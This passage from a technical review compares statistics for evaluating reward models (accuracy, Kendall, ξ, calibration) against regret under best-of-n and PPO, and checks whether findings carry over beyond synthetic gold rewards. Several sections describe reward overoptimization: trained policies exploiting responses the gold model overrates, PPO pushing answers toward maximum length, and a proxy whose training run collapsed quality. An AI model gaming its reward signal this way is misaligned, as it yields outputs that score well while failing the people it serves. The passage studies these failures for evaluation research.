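Both proxies rank two responses with close to chance accuracy when the responses are almost equally good, and correctly when one is much better. Pairs with a moderate difference in quality therefore separate the proxies best, and both combinations that worked well use such pairs. This doesn't explain why the best combination differs between best-of-n and PPO.

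Random label flips probably make poor responses more informative. A reward model trained on many flipped labels makes more mistakes everywhere, so its mistakes on poor responses indicate how many it makes on good ones. A public reward model might compare poor responses accurately and still give its highest scores to one type of bad response. A test made only of middling and poor pairs could miss that flaw, which can cause high regret under best-of-n.

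### More responses per prompt

A test with five responses per prompt gives ten pairs per prompt instead of one and allows statistics that describe a whole ranking. Wen and colleagues compared nine such statistics with ordinary accuracy on a single pair.

| Statistic | Correlation with regret, best-of-n | Correlation with regret, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one pair | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy on all ten pairs | 0.656 | 0.671 |
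| Kendall correlation | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Share of attainable gain in best-of-5 | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| Reciprocal gold rank of the proxy's first choice | 0.650 | 0.675 |
| NDCG, which gives the top of the ranking more weight | 0.655 | 0.658 |
| Chatterjee's ξ | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| Calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Using all ten pairs raises the correlation by only 0.02 to 0.03. The larger benefit is a more stable correlation. For best-of-n, drawing new test responses changes the correlation by about 0.039 with one pair and 0.015 with ten.

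Apart from calibration error, the choice of statistic hardly matters. Without ties, the Kendall correlation is accuracy on a different scale, so the two should predict regret equally well. Their values differ by 0.009 under best-of-n and 0.015 under PPO, so details of the calculation or sampling can produce gaps of that size. Chatterjee's ξ has the highest value in both columns, but it exceeds the Kendall correlation by only 0.012 and 0.002.

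There is also a reason to avoid ξ. To calculate it, one sorts the $N$ responses by gold reward, writes down their proxy ranks $R_1, \dots, R_N$ in that order, and adds up the jumps between neighbours:

$$\xi = 1 - \frac{3\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}|R_{i+1}-R_i|}{N^2-1}.$$

With five responses, a perfect ranking has four jumps of one, so ξ is 0.5. A fully reversed ranking has the same jumps and so the same score. ξ alone therefore cannot distinguish an excellent reward model from one that prefers the worst responses, though this caused no problem among ten reward models all trained for the same task.

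The share of attainable gain in best-of-5 is the NDR on a small scale, but it predicts the regret of best-of-1,280 only 0.01 better than accuracy on all ten pairs does. It uses only the response the proxy scores highest, and it requires numerical gold rewards.

Calibration error instead measures whether a reward model is right as often as its scores imply. For example, a well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when the Bradley-Terry formula gives its preferred response an 80% chance. A poor reward model can be well calibrated if it gives every response nearly the same score. Doubling all of a good model's scores can ruin its calibration without changing which responses best-of-n selects.

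### Comparing tests of equal cost

Collecting five responses per prompt takes more work than collecting two, so Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison with the total number of responses fixed. More responses per prompt still generally worked better than more prompts, with either Llama 3 or Qwen2.5-7B as the policy. This isn't surprising, because the same number of responses gives more pairs when each prompt has more of them. For example, 3,000 responses give 1,500 pairs with two responses on each of 1,500 prompts, but 6,000 pairs with five responses on each of 600 prompts.

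The advantage shrank as the test grew. Expanding the test beyond about 5,500 responses (two for each of the 2,733 RewardBench prompts) brought little further improvement. A very large test measures accuracy almost exactly, but accuracy explains only part of regret.

Human judgments usually cost more than generating responses, so Wen and colleagues also fixed the number of pairwise comparisons. They simulated labellers who prefer the response with the higher gold reward 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 0.5, and 88% of the time when they differ by 1. They then sorted the responses to each prompt using these noisy comparisons.

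Sorting saves labels because some orders follow from others. If a labeller prefers A to B and B to C, nobody has to compare A with C. An efficient procedure can sort five responses with at most seven comparisons, which gives the order of all ten pairs. So 700 comparisons are enough for either 700 prompts with one pair each or 100 prompts with ten pairs each. The second test has 1,000 pairs, but it covers far fewer prompts, and one mistaken judgment can put several pairs in the wrong order.

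At equal labelling cost, extra responses per prompt still helped under best-of-n, although with a small budget the benefit shrank quickly as their number grew. They gave no significant advantage under PPO, so spending the budget on more prompts is at least as good when the reward model is meant for policy-gradient training.

### A test set for one use

Suppose a developer wants to choose one of five public reward models for a short GRPO run that will train an 8-billion-parameter chat model on 20,000 prompts. The developer can pay for 3,000 human comparisons. A reasonable test would look like this.

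| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Draw 2,500 test prompts at random from the 20,000 training prompts | Evidence, though the benchmark comparison also changed the responses |
| Compare overall accuracy, not accuracy in each category | Evidence: matching categories hardly helped under PPO |
| Let the initial policy write the responses | Evidence, but mainly from proxies that specialised |
| Label one pair per prompt | Evidence: more responses didn't help PPO at equal cost |
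| Pair a top response with a middling one on half the prompts | Evidence from a single experiment |
| Use random pairs on the other half | Inference |
| Find the top and middling responses with a sixth reward model | Inference |
| Spend the last 500 comparisons on each candidate's favourite responses | Inference from theory |
| Use plain accuracy and treat small differences as ties | Evidence for accuracy, calculation for the size of a tie |

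The developer has no gold reward, so the sixth reward model sorts eight responses per prompt. People still decide which response in a pair is better, so a sorting mistake only makes a pair less useful. But if the sixth model shares a flaw with a candidate, it may rarely select the pairs that would expose that flaw, a risk the random pairs reduce.

The last 500 comparisons are meant to reveal errors that random pairs almost never contain. For each candidate, the policy generates 64 responses to each of 100 prompts, and people compare the candidate's highest-scoring response with a random one. If the candidate has 75% accuracy and its errors are random, its highest-scoring response should win about 90% of the time, or somewhat less often with imperfect labellers. A candidate whose highest-scoring responses win only half the time has a serious flaw at the top of its ranking, even if its overall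 accuracy is high. This check can't find errors on responses too rare to appear in 64 samples.

How small an accuracy difference must be to count as a tie depends on how often the two candidates disagree. If they order 15% of the pairs differently, the standard error of the difference in their accuracies is about $\sqrt{0.15/2500}$, or 0.8 percentage points. The developer should then treat differences below about 1.5 points as ties. Reward variance on the same responses could break a tie, but the evidence for using it with public reward models is weak, and short trial runs with the tied candidates would be more reliable.

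If the developer wanted best-of-16 selection for a math tutor instead, the test prompts should all be math problems, because math accuracy predicted math regret far better than accuracy on other kinds of prompts did. Sorting three to five responses per prompt would also be worthwhile. The check on the responses the reward model scores highest should use 16 samples per prompt, the same number it will select from in use.

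## Whether results with a synthetic gold reward carry over to other measures of quality

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from experiments in which a reward model defines quality. That model is a trained network with biases. It may share data or architecture with the proxies, and it always gives the same answer, whereas people disagree. When researchers changed the measure of quality, they again found that accuracy is a weak predictor of the result of policy-gradient training. However, the choice of gold model can affect which reward model performs best.

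### How a flawed gold reward changes measured regret

A bias in the gold model can make regret look too low or too high, depending on whether the proxy shares it. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 and the gold model adds a bias with a variance of 0.5, such as extra points for confident wording. Two proxies each have errors with a total variance of 1. Half of proxy A's error variance comes from the gold model's bias and half from random noise, while proxy B's errors are all random noise. If quality, bias and noise are normal and independent, regret under best-of-n is one minus a correlation, as before.

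| Proxy | Regret against true quality | Regret measured with the gold model |
|---|---|---|
| A, shares the gold model's bias | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| B, doesn't share it | 0.29 | 0.42 |

The proxies are equally good, but A looks much better in the experiment. Selecting with the gold model itself has a regret of 0.18 against true quality and zero in the experiment.

The policy trained on the gold reward can also exploit the gold model's mistakes. Suppose this training raises the gold reward by 2.0, but 0.5 of that comes from responses the gold model overrates. If training on a proxy raises the gold reward by 1.2, all of it real, the measured regret is (2.0 − 1.2)/2.0 = 0.4. Using only real gains, the regret is (1.5 − 1.2)/1.5 = 0.2.

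The consistent labels from a synthetic gold reward mostly make the experiment easier than real life. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) list the greater variability of human preferences as a limitation of their synthetic experiments. Proxies trained on consistent labels should have lower regret than proxies trained on human labels. Consistent labels also make accuracy more informative. If labellers are wrong on a random 25% of pairs, proxies with true accuracies of 90% and 80% appear to have accuracies of 70% and 65%, and chance can hide the smaller gap more easily.

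Experimenters can imitate random labeling mistakes by flipping labels. When Dai and colleagues flipped 15% of them, every training method they tried reached a lower gold reward. Flipping labels doesn't imitate real differences in what people want. When users want different things, a policy can have low regret for most of them and high regret for the rest, which a single gold reward can't represent.

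The main defence of synthetic gold rewards is that measuring regret requires a known reward that is practical to compute many times. Shang and colleagues trained 156 policies and scored ten responses from each policy to each of 500 prompts. Those 780,000 scores would take people 13,000 hours at one minute each. Dai and colleagues add that people can't provide scores fast enough to follow a policy during training. This defence assumes only that the relation between accuracy and regret stays similar under other reasonable measures of quality, even if the gold model's scores are not an accurate measure of it.

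### Replacing the gold reward model

Shang and colleagues repeated their experiment on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the gold reward instead of ArmoRM, which became one of the 13 proxies. The two gold models put about 80% of response pairs in the same order, but the results of the two experiments were very different.

| | ArmoRM as gold | Skywork as gold |
|---|---|---|
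| Spearman correlation of accuracy with gold gain | −0.11 | 0.76 |
| Selection regret when choosing by accuracy | 17.7% | 5.4% |
| Places of the other five Skywork models, out of 13 proxies | 5 to 9 | 1 to 5 |
| Place of the other gold model when used as a proxy | 11 | 9 |

The other five Skywork models come from the same developer and model series as the new gold model. They agree with it on 85% to 90% of pairs, and training on them raises the gold model's score most. This similarity explains part of the higher correlation. It can't explain the whole increase, because the correlation also rises from −0.07 to 0.54 among the seven proxies from other families that appear in both experiments. With only seven proxies, though, that rise could be due to chance.

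Across the 12 proxies that appear in both experiments, the rank correlation between the two sets of gold gains is only 0.10. Some of this disagreement is noise, since repeated runs on the same proxy with Skywork as gold typically varied by about 0.1, more than most of the differences between proxies. Even so, results from one gold model aren't enough to safely conclude which public reward model is best to train on. Leaving out proxies related to the gold model would at least remove an obvious source of false agreement.

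Changing the prompts had a smaller effect. With ArmoRM as gold and training prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the correlation between accuracy and gold gain was −0.27. The weak relation found with UltraFeedback prompts therefore also appears with WildChat prompts, though it may be specific to ArmoRM.

The failure of internlm2-1_8b-reward did carry over. Training the small Llama policy on this proxy also lowered the Skywork score, by 1.77, while training on any of the other proxies raised it.

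### Win rates from a GPT judge

Shang and colleagues also replaced the gold reward with an OpenAI model that compared each trained policy's responses with those of the initial policy. GPT-4 Turbo judged three of the policies and GPT-4.1 judged Qwen. The table gives Spearman correlations across the 13 reward models, calculated from the published results. Accuracy is still measured as agreement with ArmoRM.

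| Policy | ArmoRM gain with GPT win rate | Accuracy with ArmoRM gain | Accuracy with GPT win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.54 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.79 | −0.11 | 0.01 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 0.83 | −0.21 | −0.24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

ArmoRM and the GPT judges agree fairly well about which policies improved most, except for Qwen. With Qwen, 12 of the 13 trained policies beat the initial one at least 91% of the time, so their win rates have little room to differ. A reward model's accuracy predicted the win rate about as poorly as it predicted the ArmoRM gain. With the larger Llama, the most accurate reward model produced the lowest win rate, 65%, and the least accurate produced the highest, 77%. The choice of prompts gives each win rate a standard error of about two percentage points, so it is unlikely to explain this difference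 alone. Variation between training runs could still explain it, because the judges compared only one run per reward model.

Harm-aware accuracy, which ignores most errors on responses that score below the policy's average, had a correlation of 0.55 with the win rate for the smaller Llama. For the other three policies, its correlation was at most about 0.03 higher than that of ordinary accuracy. Its advantage under ArmoRM therefore carries over to the win rate for one of the four policies.

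The judges also confirmed the failure with the internlm2 reward model. The small Llama policy trained on it won 0.9% of comparisons with the policy it started from, and the Qwen policy won 19%.

These checks are not fully independent. ArmoRM's training data includes GPT-4's ratings from UltraFeedback, so ArmoRM and a GPT judge may share biases, and a preference for long answers is a likely one. In the experiments by Dai and colleagues, plain PPO pushed responses towards the maximum length allowed. If both measures reward length, their agreement doesn't show that people would also prefer those responses.

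Wen and colleagues compared reward models' accuracy on RewardBench with MT-Bench scores after best-of-32 selection. MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn questions, and GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10. This comparison can test whether RewardBench accuracy predicts the grades of the selected responses, but it doesn't measure regret unless GPT-4 also grades the responses that the reward model didn't select. Best-of-32 is also a mild test because its KL divergence from the initial policy is about 2.5, compared with 6.2 for the best-of-1,280 selection in their main experiment. A reward model is therefore less likely to select rare responses that it badly overrates.

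### Overoptimization judged by GPT-4o

Dai and colleagues asked whether overoptimization also appears without a gold reward model. Their training method, BSPO, penalizes words that would be very unlikely in the reward model's training data, because the reward model's scores are least reliable for those words. In their synthetic experiments, the gold reward kept rising under BSPO but fell late in training under most other methods.

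For the check, the researchers trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters directly on UltraFeedback preferences and used it to train policies with three methods. GPT-4o compared the policies after 79 and 158 training steps. The reward model's score rose throughout training under all three methods.

| Training method | Win rate against the initial policy, 79 steps | 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
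| Plain PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO on the lowest score from several reward models | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The change under plain PPO is small, though Dai and colleagues describe it as a severe decline. In a direct comparison, the earlier PPO policy beat the later one 52.6% of the time. Most of the published win rates are multiples of 1/252, which suggests about 250 test prompts and a standard error of about three percentage points, so a drop of this size could easily be chance. BSPO's advantage over the initial policy is too large to be explained by chance.

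The result supports the synthetic finding that BSPO works better than plain PPO, but it is only weak evidence that the rise and fall of the gold reward carries over. The set-up is more like an experiment with a very large gold model than a study with people, although Dai and colleagues call it non-synthetic. GPT-4 supplied the preferences that trained the reward model, and Dai and colleagues used GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, to imitate human judgment.

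### Two equally accurate reward models, one failed run

A more independent test is to measure what the trained policy can do. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-8B separately with each of two generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before picking the better of two responses. The policy received a reward of +1 if the reward model preferred its response to one from another language model, and −1 otherwise. All other settings were the same.

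| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Reward during training | Rose | Rose |
| Policy's average score on capability tests | Improved | Collapsed |

The tests covered math, science, coding, instruction following and conversation. The policy's average score rose from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B. The correlations published by Lai and colleagues imply that they used a score of about 54.8 for the RRM-32B run.

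This is good evidence that equally accurate reward models can produce very different policies even when no gold reward model is involved. It doesn't measure regret, because nobody can train a policy on the "true" reward for comparison. The tests also don't closely match the training, since the training prompts came from human chats and half of the eight tests measure math, science and coding. A policy can get worse at math because nothing in training preserved that skill, even if the reward model judged the chats correctly. Lai and colleagues report only one run per reward model, and Qwen3-14B comes from the same model family as the policy, which may have helped.

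Their explanation is that RRM-32B often reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons, such as preferring a response for its bullet points when its real advantage is empathy. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write a reference explanation for each pair and to check whether the reward model's reasoning matched it. On HelpSteer3, the reasoning behind 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts didn't match, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. They defined a fidelity score as the share of pairs with both a correct verdict and matching reasoning.

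Across seven reward models, the fidelity score predicted the policy's average test score far better than accuracy did, but that comparison depends heavily on the one failed run (RRM-32B). The table gives Pearson correlations with and without that run. The values without it are calculated from the published scores.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, all seven | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
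|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

When RRM-32B is excluded, accuracy is also a reasonable predictor, and six reward models are too few to establish how much better fidelity is. The fidelity score also has a version of the original problem, because Gemini 3 Pro writes the reference explanations and checks whether other explanations match them. When Gemini 3 Pro is graded as a reward model, it has the highest fidelity score on two of the three benchmarks.

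### Questions with verifiable answers

For some questions, a program can check whether an answer is correct, so no model has to judge quality. Viola used published data of this kind from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that also includes the human preferences used above. The data cover five tests, on science, general knowledge, math, coding and instruction following, with about 500 questions per test and 32 sampled answers per question. Viola selected one answer per question using the scores of 14 reward models, one of which is a simple baseline that scores answers by length.

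Every question in the data has at least one correct and one incorrect answer, so perfect selection would always succeed, and a reward model's regret is the share of questions on which it picks a wrong answer. Viola compared how pairwise accuracy and regret ranked the 14 models on each test. The median Kendall correlation between high accuracy and low regret was 0.86, which means accuracy put about 93% of pairs of reward models in the right order, ignoring ties. The Pearson correlation between reward scores and correctness predicted regret less well, at 0.64.

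Yet by Viola's own worst-case bound, the accuracies of these reward models guarantee nothing about their regret. Both results can be true because the bound covers every possible pattern of errors, while the audit covers 14 actual reward models. For example, a question with 16 correct and 16 wrong answers has 256 pairs with one of each. A reward model that ranks one wrong answer first and makes no other mistake orders 240 of these pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 94%, but it always returns that wrong answer. If a reward model instead has 75% accuracy, and its scores for correct and wrong answers are normally distributed with the same spread, it returns a correct answer about 90% of the time, because it has no particular tendency to put a wrong answer first.

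If all reward models make the same kind of error as this one, accuracy ranks them perfectly. The high correlation suggests that the errors of the 14 models were similar enough for accuracy to rank them well. A new reward model could still make the other kind of error, so the guarantee remains vacuous. Including weak reward models such as the length baseline probably also raised the correlation.

Of all these checks, the audit gives the best evidence that accuracy can predict regret without a synthetic gold reward, but only under favourable conditions. Viola measured accuracy on the same answers from which the reward models selected, so the test data exactly matched the data used for selection. The audit also didn't cover policy-gradient training, where accuracy has predicted results much less well, or open-ended requests on which people might disagree. Reward models can also be poor even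 when accuracy ranks them well. In 30 of the 70 combinations of reward model and test, selection did worse than the best rule of always returning the answer in a fixed position, such as the seventh.
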